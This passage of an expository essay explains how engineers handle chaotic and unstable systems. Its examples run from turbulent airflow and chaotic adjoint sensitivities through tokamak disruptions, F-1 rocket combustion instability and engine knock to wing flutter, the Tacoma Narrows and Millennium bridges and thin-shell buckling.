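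Changing the model can also remove the error. The widely used SST model predicts too much separation and therefore too early a stall. *Field Inversion Symbolic Regression with Embedded Equation Learner* (2026) describes a correction that raises the eddy viscosity where the flow shears strongly. On a wing section with a flap, the corrected model accurately predicted the stall angle and maximum lift. This test covered one fairly simple shape, but no such correction could have worked if the error had come from unpredictable eddies.

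Zauner and colleagues found that RANS results near stall also depended on how they started the calculation. This can happen without chaos when the averaged equations have more than one steady solution, because the starting point can determine which one the calculation reaches.

Large-eddy simulation (LES) contains chaotic eddies, so a short run gives a noisy average. Longer runs reduce the noise but not the wall model's errors. *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) tested a new wall model and a standard one on the workshop aircraft. Both models deviated significantly from the reference data near and beyond stall, probably because of errors in how the simulations treated the wall.

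### The onset of turbulence and extreme loads

Averages are least useful in a pipe near the onset of turbulence, because the flow can be in either of two states. At a Reynolds number of 3,000, turbulent flow has about twice the friction factor of laminar flow. Laminar pipe flow withstands small disturbances, so only a large enough disturbance starts turbulence, and near the onset the turbulence can die out without warning.

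Faisst and Eckhardt simulated pipe flow at a Reynolds number of 2,000. In one range of starting conditions, changing the strength of the initial disturbance by 0.03% changed the lifetime of the turbulence almost fourfold. They compare the flow to a particle that bounces chaotically around a box until it escapes through a tiny hole, at a time nobody can predict. The distribution of lifetimes was regular, however. The probability that turbulence was still present after a time t fell as exp(−εt), so it was equally likely to decay in the next second however long it had lasted.

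They suggested that the lifetime of turbulence might become infinite near a Reynolds number of 2,250. Later experiments indicated that the lifetime stays finite but grows extremely fast with Reynolds number, and that turbulence persists above about 2,040 because it spreads along the pipe faster than it dies out. Engineers avoid the problem by choosing a pipe and speed that keep the flow well within the laminar or turbulent range, or by roughening the surface to trigger turbulence.

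Extreme loads are harder to estimate than average loads because they are rare. A designer who needs the strongest gust in fifty years may have only twenty years of records, and has to fit a probability curve to the highest gusts and extend it. This gives the probability of such a gust, but not when it will come. A structure that stands for thirty years has a 45% chance of meeting a gust so strong that it occurs on average once in fifty years. The curve is least certain at its far end, where there are the fewest data. Aircraft designers also add a margin, and normally make the structure withstand 1.5 times the largest load they expect in service.

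### Why chaos makes designs hard to improve

Chaos makes it hard to calculate how a small change to a wing would alter its average lift or drag, because the adjoint method fails in chaotic simulations. A wing's shape may have hundreds of adjustable dimensions, and this method normally calculates the effect of changing each of them by solving one set of equations backwards in time. A computer can then use the results to improve the whole shape step by step.

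Blonigan, Fernandez and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a chaotic adjoint for LES*, explain the failure. Write the simulation as du/dt = F(u, s), where u is the state of the flow and s one dimension of the design. The sensitivity of the state, v = ∂u/∂s, then obeys

dv/dt = (∂F/∂u) v + ∂F/∂s

The last term continually adds small disturbances, and the first term makes them grow at the rate of the largest Lyapunov exponent. The computed sensitivity of an average therefore grows exponentially with the length of the run, although a longer run makes the average more accurate. In the adjoint method, the same growth occurs backwards in time.

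In the water pipe, v would grow by a factor of more than 10⁷⁰ in one second. The true effect of a design change is modest. For example, making the pipe 1% wider lowers the pressure drop by about 5% at the same flow rate. The calculation goes wrong because it compares two flows that start in the same state but soon have different eddies in different places. Over any fixed time, most of the difference between the flows is unrelated to their averages.

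Designers can instead run a long simulation of each design and subtract the averages. But a small design change has a small effect that is easily lost in the noise, and every dimension needs its own run.

### Shadowing and its cost

A long-time average does not depend on where the flow starts, so the two flows can begin in different states. Shadowing methods look for a flow past the altered design that stays close to the original flow throughout the run. The first version, least-squares shadowing, finds the solution v that is smallest over the whole period and lets time run slightly faster or slower in the altered flow. This v does not grow exponentially, so it gives a usable sensitivity.

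This works but takes a lot of computation, because the computer has to solve for every moment of the run at once. Blonigan and colleagues describe a two-dimensional wing section on a grid of only 2,218 points, which required a system of about 22 million equations and up to 300,000 rounds of calculation.

A version that needs less computation corrects only the directions in which errors grow. It takes one extra simulation for each positive Lyapunov exponent, plus one more. Blonigan and colleagues found at least two positive exponents in the wake of a blunt body at a Reynolds number of 900, so that flow needs at least three extra simulations. For a mildly turbulent channel, they computed 118 exponents, all positive, and extrapolated to a total of 1,200 to 1,500 positive ones. *Hyperbolicity, shadowing directions and sensitivity analysis of a turbulent three-dimensional flow* (2017) obtained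 sensitivities for a three-dimensional flow with 40 extra solutions. The number of extra simulations thus varies greatly from flow to flow, but it rises with the Reynolds number, which is very high for an airliner.

Shadowing can also give wrong answers. *A stabilized march approach to adjoint-based sensitivity analysis of chaotic flows* (2025), which replaces the least-squares step with a different calculation, notes that the nearby flow may be unphysical. If so, its average may differ from that of a typical flow past the new design.

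*OGF* (2025), which proposes a method of its own, lists seven families of existing remedies. One is to stop the adjoint before it grows too large, but this misses any effect that takes longer to appear. Another is to replace the chaotic flow with an exactly repeating orbit, along which sensitivities stay finite. *Variational Newton-Krylov descent for periodic orbits of two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow* (2026) reports that long repeating orbits appear to reproduce the averages of Lorenz's equations, but leaves open whether they do so for turbulence.

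Wang and Zaki (2026), in *Mitigating adjoint chaos in wall turbulence*, studied which earlier motions in a channel most affect the friction that a sensor measures at the wall. The adjoint of each individual flow, which gives this sensitivity, grew exponentially backwards in time, although the mean over many flows should decay. Averaging many individual adjoints is slow because a few enormous values dominate the mean. They therefore averaged before differentiating and computed the mean adjoint directly, with an eddy viscosity in place of the fluctuations. This avoids the growth but brings back the assumptions of a turbulence model.

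Designers who want more lift near stall must therefore choose between RANS, which gives well-behaved sensitivities but often predicts stall wrongly, and LES, which predicts stall better but needs too much computation to give sensitivities. Coleman and colleagues report that designs cannot currently be optimised with simulations that resolve the eddies. Engineers can still use such simulations, as they use wind tunnels, to check a design they have reached by other means.

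### Fusion plasmas

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. Physicists hope to make the nuclei fuse and release energy. Turbulence in the plasma carries heat outwards. The energy confinement time τ, which is the energy stored in the plasma divided by the power it loses, measures how well the machine keeps the heat in.

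To design a new machine, physicists commonly estimate τ from a formula fitted to measurements from many earlier ones. The standard formula for high-performance operation includes

τ ∝ I^0.93 R^1.97 P^−0.69

where I is the current in the plasma, R the radius of the ring and P the heating power. Weaker factors cover the magnetic field, density and shape. If everything else stays the same, doubling the radius nearly quadruples the confinement time, and doubling the heating power cuts it by about 38%. For ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, the formula gives about 3.6 seconds. Nobody has to follow a single eddy to obtain this figure, but ITER is about twice the radius of the largest machines behind the formula, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

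Confinement improves if the magnets stretch the plasma vertically, but a stretched plasma is unstable. If it drifts slightly upwards, the magnets pull it further up. Metal walls around the plasma slow the drift, because the movement induces currents in them that push back. This usually gives the control system between a few milliseconds and a few tenths of a second to respond. Sensors track the plasma's position, and a computer continually adjusts the currents in the coils to push it back. The plasma is easier to control than a turbulent flow would be, because only one simple motion grows and engineers know its direction in advance. If the plasma drifts too far for the coils to push it back, the system loses control of it.

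A disruption is a sudden collapse of confinement. The plasma can lose most of its heat within about a millisecond and its current soon afterwards, which may damage the walls and put large forces on the structure. Disruptions become likely beyond certain known limits on density, pressure and current, so operators normally stay within them. But disruptions also occur inside those limits, when a magnetic disturbance grows unexpectedly, a flake of material falls from the wall into the plasma or a piece of equipment fails. Even perfect knowledge of the plasma would not be enough to predict a disruption caused by a falling flake.

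Statistical alarms trained on thousands of past runs can catch many disruptions tens or hundreds of milliseconds ahead. They tend to miss more disruptions or give more false alarms on a machine they were not trained on, and a large new tokamak cannot safely produce hundreds of disruptions to train them. ITER's designers therefore plan to fire frozen pellets into the plasma when an alarm sounds, so that the plasma radiates its heat over the whole wall instead of scorching one spot.

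## Combustion in rockets, gas turbines and car engines

Engines burn fuel in turbulent gas, so the details of a flame are as unpredictable as the eddies in a pipe. The heat from the flame can also drive a sound wave strong enough to wreck the engine. This wave is a regular oscillation that is easy to forecast once it has started, and engineers have learned to prevent it without forecasting the flame.

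### How heat feeds a sound wave

A combustion chamber resonates at certain frequencies, as an organ pipe does. A pressure wave that crosses the flame disturbs the supply and mixing of fuel and air, so the heat release rises and falls at the wave's frequency. In 1878 Lord Rayleigh explained when these variations strengthen the wave. Heat released while the gas is compressed adds energy to the wave by making the gas push harder as it expands, while heat released at low pressure removes energy. Engineers call the wave's growth thermoacoustic instability.

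Rayleigh's criterion can be written as an energy balance over one cycle. The wave grows if

(γ − 1)/(γp̄) ∫∫ p′q′ dt dV > E

where p′ is the departure of the pressure from its mean p̄, q′ the departure of the heat release per unit volume from its own mean, and γ the ratio of the gas's two heat capacities. The integral covers one cycle and the whole volume of the chamber. E is the energy that the wave loses in a cycle, for instance through friction and through sound that escapes from the nozzle.

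If the fluctuations in pressure (p′) and heat release (q′) are sine waves of amplitude P and Q, and the heat release lags the pressure by an angle φ, the average of p′q′ is ½PQ cos φ. This is positive when the lag is less than a quarter of a cycle. At 500 cycles a second, a quarter of a cycle lasts half a millisecond, so a slight change in how long the fuel takes to evaporate and burn can determine whether the wave grows or dies out.

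A growing wave levels off, partly because the heat release cannot fall below zero. The wave then repeats at a steady strength, so it is a threshold instability without chaos.

### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Each burned about 2.6 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second, at 77 times atmospheric pressure. The propellants entered through the injector, a flat plate about a metre wide with many small holes.

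Between January 1959 and May 1960, engineers ran 44 full-scale injector tests for the F-1 rocket engine. In 20 of them, the pressure began to oscillate spontaneously, with swings well above the mean chamber pressure, and the flame burned the injector's face (Oefelein and Yang, 1993, *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*). The oscillation was usually a wave that spun around the chamber about 500 times a second. Sonny Morea, who managed the engine's development, told NASA that it could burn through the thrust chamber within milliseconds. NASA's *Stages to Saturn* calls scaling up the injector of the H-1, a smaller, proven engine, "basically impossible".

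In October 1962 NASA and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, began Project First, which accounted for about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale firings in the engine's development. Engineers tried 14 basic hole patterns and 15 arrangements of baffles, dividers that stick out from the injector's face and obstruct the sideways motion of the gas. Over 90% of the firings used one family of hole patterns with baffles 7.6 cm long that formed 13 compartments.

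The engineers tested whether an engine would recover from a disturbance by setting off a small bomb inside it, usually within a second of reaching full thrust. The charge weighed 13.5 grains, or just under a gram, and the initial pressure jump was about as large as the mean chamber pressure. They measured how long the resulting oscillation took to die away. Project First began with three designs, and in all of them the oscillation continued until the engineers cut off the propellants.

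Bombs were necessary because running without an oscillation is weak evidence that an engine is safe. One later injector ran for 38,798 seconds without a spontaneous oscillation. But if the risk is the same in every second, an engine that fails on average once in 13,000 seconds still has about a 5% chance of running that long without failing. A rocket with five such engines, each burning for two and a half minutes, would fail on about one launch in 17.

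Several changes to the baffled injectors shortened the recovery. These examples from Oefelein and Yang come from different injectors, so they are not successive steps in one design:

| Change | Recovery time before | Recovery time after |
|---|---|---|
| Larger fuel holes, and so slower fuel jets | no recovery | 183 ms on average |
| Slower fuel jets that met further from the plate | 183 ms on average | 27 ms on average |
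| Oxygen sprays tilted away from the baffles | about 60 ms | under 13 ms |
| Wider gap between the outer holes and the wall | 165 ms on average | 7 ms on average |

The engineers had partial explanations. Larger holes make larger fuel drops, which evaporate more slowly and burn further from the injector, where the spinning wave gains less energy. The engineers rejected the wider gap because it reduced performance too much. Baffles also reduced performance, because they had to be cooled with fuel, but no injector without them recovered from a bomb.

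Testing was a more reliable guide than theory. Some engines had repeated pressure surges after a test bomb went off, and a calculation in Rocketdyne's *F-1 Combustion Stability Program Report* for late 1964 indicated that a pressure drop of about 26 bar in the oxygen supply would make the injector stable. A modified injector reached 24 bar, but the surges persisted. A pressure wave could throw pockets of the liquid fuel film that cooled the chamber wall into the flame, and the engineers later made surges much rarer by reducing this film. They never fully explained a weaker "buzz" at 500 cycles a second.

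In late 1964 the rules allowed the engine 100 milliseconds to recover, but the final standard was 45 milliseconds, or about 22 cycles of the wave. The engine completed its stability demonstrations by November 1965 and qualified for crewed flight in September 1966. According to NASA, 65 of these engines then launched 13 Saturn Vs without combustion instability.

Nobody had predicted the flame in detail, but the engineers needed only to know that the pressure would return to normal after a disturbance as violent as the bomb's, and they could measure that directly. In 1993 Oefelein and Yang still considered full-scale test data the most reliable guide to design. The lack of a good theory made the F-1 slow and expensive to develop, but the engineers still succeeded. Chaos was at most part of the difficulty, which also came from the interactions among spraying, evaporation, mixing and burning.

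### Gas turbines, where the chaotic state is the safe one

Gas turbines for power stations often burn a lean mixture, one with more air than the fuel needs, because the cooler flame forms less nitrogen oxide. But lean flames are prone to thermoacoustic instability. Engineers describe the mixture by its equivalence ratio, which is 1 when there is exactly enough air to burn all the fuel and below 1 when the mixture is lean.

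R. I. Sujith and colleagues have studied the onset of the instability in laboratory combustors. *Vortical interactions in turbulent thermoacoustic systems* (2023) describes one in which a blunt obstacle holds the flame in place in a turbulent flow. At an equivalence ratio of 1, the combustor produces ordinary combustion noise, which is weak and irregular. As the experimenters slowly lower the ratio, bursts of regular oscillation interrupt the noise. At still lower ratios, the bursts merge into a strong, continuous oscillation.

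Sujith and colleagues argued in *Loss of chaos in combustion noise as a precursor of impending combustion instability* (2013) that the noise is chaotic and that the chaos disappears as the instability approaches. The 0–1 test, one way to measure this, converts a pressure record into a path on a plane. The path stays within a limited area if the record is regular, giving a score near 0, and wanders like a random walk if the record is chaotic, giving a score near 1. But random noise also scores near 1, so the test cannot establish chaos by itself. Sujith and colleagues therefore added surrogate data tests in *Detecting deterministic nature of pressure measurements from a turbulent combustor* (2015). These indicated that the noise has deterministic structure of high dimension, meaning a few variables cannot describe it.

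The oscillation in this combustor is dangerous because the flame has become orderly, so trying to suppress the chaos would be a mistake. In the noisy state, different parts of the flame release heat at different moments, and their contributions to Rayleigh's integral mostly cancel. If 10,000 equal patches of flame release heat at independent times, the total is typically about 100 times one patch's contribution, because random contributions add up as the square root of their number. If they all pulse in step with the pressure, the total is 10,000 times one patch's contribution.

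This also allows early warning. A monitor can track the 0–1 score or count the bursts, so an operator can change the mixture before the oscillation becomes continuous. *Intermittency route to thermoacoustic instability in turbulent combustors* (2014), also from Sujith's group, studies these bursts. *Critical region in the spatiotemporal dynamics of a turbulent thermoacoustic system* (2020) uses flow measurements to look for the region where a small, fixed change would best suppress the oscillation.

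It may be possible to explain the noise without chaos. Clavin, Kim and Williams (1994), in *Turbulence-induced noise effects on high-frequency combustion instabilities*, treated turbulence as random noise acting on the sound wave. In their model, bursts occur when random pushes excite a weakly damped wave, and they become more frequent as the damping approaches zero. Surrogate tests cannot rule out every kind of noise. The dispute matters little to an operator, because more frequent bursts are a warning either way.

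Combustion may also be neither chaotic nor orderly. *Metamorphosis of transition to periodic oscillations in a turbulent reactive flow system* (2024) cites a report of a strange nonchaotic attractor in such a flow, a motion that never repeats but in which nearby states do not separate exponentially.

A more practical problem is that some combustors jump abruptly to the strong oscillation, which can leave little time to react. *Explosive synchronization in a turbulent reactive flow system* (2023) is about such jumps. The laboratory experiments typically change the mixture slowly, but a power station may have to change its output quickly. An alarm level that works in one combustor may also need recalibrating for another.

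More recent work describes the onset as synchronisation, in which many small oscillators begin to oscillate together. *A reduced-order mean-field synchronization model for thermoacoustic systems* (2025) replaces these oscillators with a few equations for their average behaviour. If such models prove reliable in full-size turbines, designers could estimate the onset from how strongly the flame's parts synchronise, without tracking each part.

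### Engine knock

In a petrol engine, a spark lights the mixture and a flame spreads across the cylinder. The burning gas expands and compresses the mixture that the flame has not yet reached. If this unburnt gas stays hot enough for long enough, it ignites by itself and burns almost instantly. The resulting pressure waves make the metallic sound known as knock, and heavy knock can damage the piston.

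At a fixed temperature and pressure the gas ignites after a delay τ, which shortens as either rises. Both change throughout the compression, so engineers add up the fraction of the delay that the gas uses in each instant. Knock begins when

∫ dt/τ = 1

before the flame has consumed the gas. For example, one millisecond at a delay of 4 milliseconds uses a quarter of the total, and another at a delay of 2 uses half. If compression then shortens the delay to 1 millisecond, the gas ignites a quarter of a millisecond later. The rule is approximate, because it reduces the chemistry to a single running total. Even so, *Study of engine knock using a Monte Carlo method* found that it predicted the measured onset of knock well, with delays from either a simple formula or a table. A full simulation of the chemical reactions also agreed well with the measurements.

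An earlier spark usually gives more power, up to a point, but it also raises the pressure and temperature of the unburnt gas. A sensor on the engine block therefore listens for knock. When it detects some, the controller delays the spark, and then moves it forward again in small steps. If it delays the spark by r degrees after each knock and advances it by a degrees after each quiet cycle, the movements balance when the share of knocking cycles is

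a/(a + r)

With a = 0.01 and r = 1, the engine settles at about one knocking cycle in a hundred. This keeps it close to its limit without the need to predict individual knocks.

Evidence indicates that knock strength varies randomly from one cycle to the next. Spelina, Peyton Jones and Frey (2014), in *Characterization of knock intensity distributions*, analysed data from a broad range of operating conditions and found that each cycle was very nearly independent of the others. Peyton Jones, Scholl and colleagues (2010), in *A cumulative-summation-based stochastic knock controller*, had concluded that a controller cannot steer individual cycles to a chosen knock strength, so they designed theirs to keep the percentage of cycles that knock at a chosen level.

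A lack of correlation does not rule out chaos. Successive values of the logistic map at r = 4 are uncorrelated, although each determines the next exactly. Shayestehmanesh (2018), in *Stochastic Characteristics of Knock and IMEP*, therefore added a chi-squared test to the usual check for correlation. The test compares how often pairs of values occur together with how often they would if they were independent, so it can detect links that correlation misses. The randomness probably comes largely from turbulence, which is chaotic within each cycle, but little of one cycle's turbulence seems to affect the knock in the next.

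### Very lean mixtures

When a petrol engine runs on a very lean mixture, each cycle affects the next. Some gas always stays in the cylinder after the exhaust stroke. If the fuel burns poorly in one cycle, this residual gas contains unburnt fuel, which enriches the next charge and makes it burn strongly. The strong burn leaves little fuel behind, so the cycle after that tends to be weak.

Daw, Finney and colleagues, in *A Simple Model for Cyclic Variations in a Spark-Ignition Engine*, combined this link with random fluctuations in the engine's parameters. Leaving out those fluctuations and the leftover air, the fuel in cycle n + 1 is roughly

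m(n + 1) = m₀ + F[1 − C(n)] m(n)

where m₀ is the fresh fuel, F the share of gas that stays in the cylinder and C the share of the fuel that burned. Take F = 0.2 and suppose that half the fuel burns. A small deviation from the steady state then grows only if 1% more fuel raises the share burned by more than about 5.5 percentage points. Burning becomes that sensitive only near the lean limit, where the flame barely survives. Daw and colleagues reported good agreement between their full model and their engine data.

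Wagner, Drallmeier and Daw (1998), in *Prior-Cycle Effects in Lean Spark Ignition Combustion*, looked for the pattern in a single-cylinder research engine. They plotted each cycle against the one before and counted recurring sequences of strong and weak burns. Near an equivalence ratio of 1, the variation looked random. As they made the mixture leaner, the variation became what they call "noisy nonlinear determinism". The point where this happened depended strongly on the swirl of the gas and the timing of fuel injection. An eight-cylinder production engine had shown similar trends.

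Almost none of the variation was thus predictable in ordinary mixtures. A pattern was visible near the lean limit, but random disturbances still limited the forecast. Finney, Kaul and Daw (2015), in *A review of deterministic effects in cyclic variability of internal combustion engines*, conclude that random variation is always present, and that the effect of one cycle on the next tends to show only near a tipping point and when something such as residual gas links the cycles strongly. This helps to explain why earlier researchers, who ran their engines under different conditions, disagreed about whether the variation was random.

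A controller can use the link by injecting slightly less fuel in the cycle after a weak burn, to allow for the fuel likely left over. This counters the alternation but not the random part. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where Daw and Finney worked, pursued better engine control of this kind with Ford under a 1995 agreement, and *Engine Control Improvement Through Application of Chaotic Time Series Analysis* (Green and Daw, 2003) reported on the project. Most petrol cars avoid the problem by running at an equivalence ratio near 1, which their catalytic converters need to clean the exhaust properly.

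## Flutter, resonance and buckling in structures

Like combustion instability, many of the structural failures engineers fear most begin when a system crosses a limit. A wing flutters above a certain speed, a footbridge sways once enough people walk on it, and a thin-walled rocket crumples above a certain load. These failures don't require chaos. Engineers can usually calculate or measure the limit and keep a stability margin, but the margin adds weight and protects only against instabilities they have thought of.

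### How a wing starts to flutter

A wing can bend up and down or twist. In still air, each of these motions, called modes, has its own frequency and dies away after a disturbance. In flight, they affect each other, because twisting changes the angle at which the wing meets the air and therefore the lift that bends it. As speed rises, the air forces typically bring the two frequencies closer together, until the wing bends and twists at a single frequency with a fixed delay between the two motions.

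This delay determines whether the air feeds energy into the wing. If the wing moves up and down with amplitude h, and the lift varies with amplitude L and runs ahead of the movement by an angle φ, the lift does work in each cycle equal to

W = πLh sin φ

The work is greatest when the lift is a quarter of a cycle ahead, because it then pushes up whenever the wing is rising and down whenever it is falling. For small motions, doubling the motion doubles the lift L, so the energy gained quadruples, as does the energy lost to damping. Whether the motion grows therefore depends on the airspeed and not on the size of the disturbance. At the critical airspeed the gain equals the loss, so the net damping is zero, and just above that speed even the smallest disturbance grows.

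To calculate the critical speed, engineers need the wing's mass, stiffness and damping and the averaged aerodynamic forces on it.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State collapsed in a steady wind on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened. At the worst moment one edge of the deck was 9 metres higher than the other, according to UNLV's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*.

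Billah and Scanlan (1991), in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks*, argued that the bridge collapsed because the wind amplified the deck's own twisting. Physics textbooks had long blamed simple resonance, in which eddies peeling off the deck at regular intervals happen to push at one of the bridge's natural frequencies. But in the wind of about 19 m/s on the morning of the collapse, eddies would have left the deck roughly once a second, while the deck was twisting once every five seconds. AIP's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* reports that physicists have gradually come to accept Billah and Scanlan's explanation.

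MIT OpenCourseWare gives a simple version of the mathematics. If θ is the angle of twist, then

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

where b is the bridge's own damping, ω sets the frequency and a is the effect of the wind, which depends on its speed. Once a exceeds b, the twisting grows as exp[(a − b)t/2]. The wind's force comes from the motion, so it always has the right frequency, whereas resonance needs an outside force that happens to match.

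The growth is exponential but not chaotic. In this equation, a 10% error in the initial twist is still a 10% error after the twist has grown a hundredfold. Other effects eventually slow the growth, but the deck still failed.

### How engineers show that an aircraft will not flutter

The US *Code of Federal Regulations* (14 CFR Ch. I, 2024) requires an airliner to be free of flutter at every combination of speed and altitude in its design envelope, and at speeds 15% beyond it. The envelope extends to the design dive speed, well above cruising speed. Air forces rise with the square of speed, so a 15% increase in speed raises them by about 32%. The aircraft must also not lose stability abruptly as it approaches its maximum speed.

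Engineers first calculate how the damping of each mode changes as the speed rises. In one common method, described in the FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), they leave out the structure's own damping and plot how much of it each mode would need to remain stable. Every important mode must be stable without structural damping below the dive speed, and with no more than a standard allowance of it below 1.15 times that speed. Engineers repeat the calculation for different fuel loads, ice on the wings and failures such as a broken engine support. They may leave out a combination of failures only if it is extremely improbable, meaning that it occurs less than once in a billion flight hours, and they must always include some combinations.

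A ground vibration test checks the model of the structure. Engineers shake the complete aircraft on supports that let it move freely, and measure the frequency, shape and damping of each mode. In flight, they disturb the aircraft by moving its control surfaces or a mass inside it, and measure how quickly the vibration dies away. They repeat this at increasing speeds and look for a clear trend in the damping. These flights stop at the highest speed the manufacturer demonstrates, so evidence for the last 15% comes from calculation and sometimes wind-tunnel models.

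### Resonance

Resonance is not an instability, because the motion stays in proportion to the force that drives it. If a force repeats at r times a structure's natural frequency, it moves the structure further than the same force would if it were steady, by a factor of

1/√[(1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²]

Here ζ is the damping ratio, which is the structure's damping divided by the least damping that would stop it from overshooting its rest position after being displaced. At r = 1 the factor is 1/(2ζ), which is 50 for a damping ratio of 1%. At r = 0.8 it is only about 2.8. A designer can therefore avoid most of the amplification by keeping the structure's natural frequency away from the frequency of the force, or reduce it by adding damping. An error of 10% in ζ changes the amplification by only about 10%.

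### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. With up to 2,000 people on it at a time, it swayed sideways so much that people held on to the rails. The owners closed it two days after it opened.

Its engineers, from the firm Arup, tested people on moving platforms and crowds on the bridge itself. In Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, they report that the average sideways force from each walker was proportional to the bridge's sideways speed. Each walker therefore cancels some of the bridge's damping. If the bridge's own damping is c₀ and each walker removes s, the sway grows once the number of walkers exceeds

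N = c₀/s

ScienceAlert's *There's a Fascinating New Explanation for Why Crowds Cause Bridges to Start* gives the critical number of walkers as about 165, though this varies with the mass, frequency and damping of the part of the span that moves. With 150 walkers, a span with that limit would still have about 9% of its damping and would seem steady. The engineers warn that a bridge's steadiness under smaller crowds does not predict its behaviour under a larger one. Measuring how quickly the sway dies away would reveal the danger earlier.

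Arup considered stiffening the bridge, but raising its lowest sideways frequency about threefold, from 0.49 to above 1.3 cycles a second, would have meant making it at least nine times as stiff. Arup instead fitted 37 viscous dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers, and added tuned mass dampers (weights on springs) as a precaution against vertical movement.

Taylor's *Damper Retrofit of the London Millennium Footbridge* reports that viscous dampers raised the bridge's damping ratio from about 0.5% to 20%. This would cut the resonance factor from 100 to 2.5. It would also raise the critical number of walkers from 165 to 6,600, far more than the roughly 2,700 people who would fill the bridge at Arup's design density of two per square metre. Taylor's company made the dampers, but the public test in January 2002 was demanding. A crowd of 2,000 crossed the bridge, and the peak sideways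 acceleration was 0.006 g, compared with 0.25 g on opening day.

### Whether walking in step caused the sway

Arup's engineers thought a few people fell into step by chance and moved the bridge slightly, and that others then found it more comfortable to walk in time with its movement. The bridge became a popular example of spontaneous synchronisation.

Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that the bridge began to sway before pedestrians fell into step. When two people walk as mirror images of each other on a still bridge, their sideways pushes cancel. If the bridge moves left during a step, one person's supporting leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. The pushes no longer cancel, and on average the difference acts in the direction the bridge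 is moving, even if the two people never walk in step.

Belykh and colleagues simulated three kinds of walker: one that could not synchronise, one that could synchronise weakly and one that tended strongly to synchronise. In all three models the sway began to grow when the total damping fell below zero, and any synchrony developed afterwards. They also reviewed about 30 bridges and found little evidence of people walking in step. The most definitive study estimated that only 20% of a crowd walked in time with the bridge. The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol swayed at two frequencies at once, and neither matched the average walking pace.

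The simulation results depend on assumptions about how people keep their balance. Walkers who place their feet according to their speed relative to the ground beneath the bridge add energy to its motion, but in one example those who judged their speed relative to the moving deck removed energy. Laboratory tests give some support to the first assumption, though Belykh and colleagues describe the evidence as limited. Even so, observations from many bridges make it unlikely that synchrony is needed to start the sway.

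The dispute matters for design. If sway required people to walk in step with the bridge, a bridge with a sideways frequency of 0.4 cycles a second would be safe, because hardly anyone walks that slowly. Arup's tests found no such lower limit on frequency. Both explanations imply a critical crowd size, which extra damping raises.

### Why thin shells buckle early

An empty drinks can may support a person who steps on it carefully, but it collapses if someone dents its side. Rocket walls have the same weakness. In theory, a perfect metal cylinder of radius r and wall thickness t buckles when the compressive stress reaches about

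0.6 E t/r

where E is the stiffness of the material. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) reports that some test cylinders buckled at only 10% of the theoretical load, and that nominally identical cylinders gave widely different results.

The main cause is small errors in shape. Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien found that a cylinder can settle into several buckled shapes at loads far below the theoretical one, so a small flaw can tip it into one of them early. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter then worked out how the strength depends on the size of the flaw. For ripples of the most harmful regular shape, his result for a metal cylinder is approximately

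(1 − λ)² = 2.5 δλ

where λ is the buckling load as a share of the theoretical load and δ the depth of the ripples as a share of the wall's thickness. Ripples one hundredth as deep as the wall is thick reduce the strength to 85% of the ideal, ripples one tenth as deep to 61%, and ripples as deep as the wall to 23%. The first tiny flaws do disproportionate harm, because the loss of strength grows roughly as the square root of their depth.

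Designers multiply the theoretical load by a knockdown factor to allow for such flaws. NASA's guidance from the 1960s set the factor for plain cylinders near the bottom of the range of test results:

γ = 1 − 0.901[1 − exp(−√(r/t)/16)]

This gives 0.58 for a cylinder whose radius is 100 times its wall thickness, 0.32 at 500 times and 0.22 at 1,000 times.

The load a plain cylinder can carry rises with the square of its wall thickness, so a factor of 0.32 requires a wall about 1.8 times as thick as a perfect cylinder would need. If better evidence justified a factor of 0.5, the wall could be about 20% thinner.

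NASA now considers the old factors often too cautious for modern rockets, because they are based on cylinders made and tested by outdated methods. The 2020 revision still provides such factors, but it also describes a method based on Koiter's theory and another based on detailed computer analysis. When engineers carefully measure a cylinder's shape, supports and loading, computer predictions of its buckling load are generally within 5% of the test result.

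Buckling is extremely sensitive to small flaws. But a flaw stays the same size until something damages the shell, so one good measurement can remove most of the uncertainty.

### Where structures do become chaotic

Thin panels in an aircraft's skin can flutter chaotically at supersonic speeds. If heat or compression has buckled a panel, it can rest bulging inwards or outwards. In simulations, a fast enough airflow can make it snap chaotically between these two shapes. At other speeds and loads, the same panel flutters regularly or stays still.

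Loose joints can have a similar effect. A control surface with some play in its hinge moves freely over a small range and then meets resistance, and this abrupt change can make its vibration chaotic.

Designers seldom need to predict chaotic motion, because they try to prevent it. Even regular flutter can crack a panel through fatigue, so they make panels stiff enough that flutter doesn't start. They also limit the play in joints, and FAA guidance suggests setting wear limits by checking stability over a range of stiffness.

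### Instabilities that nobody had foreseen

Safety margins have failed when designers did not know which instability to look for. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge checked that it could withstand the steady push of the wind, but not whether the wind could amplify its twisting.

In 1959 and 1960 two Lockheed Electra airliners lost wings in flight, and 97 people died. Investigators concluded that weakened engine mountings had let the engines and propellers wobble like spinning tops, which drove the wings into flutter. An Electra with sound mountings had an adequate margin against flutter. According to the FAA, in 1964 the agency required the whole aircraft to remain free of flutter after any single failure and added special provisions for turboprops like the Electra.

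The designers of the Millennium Bridge could in principle have known about the danger of sideways sway. Engineers had reported it on a German footbridge in 1972, and a film showed the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying under a crowd of demonstrators in 1975. But few bridge engineers had heard of these cases, and standard design checks did not cover the effect. Ingenia's account, written before the repaired bridge reopened, recommends adding the effect to those checks.

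## Chemical reactors, synthesis and crystal forms

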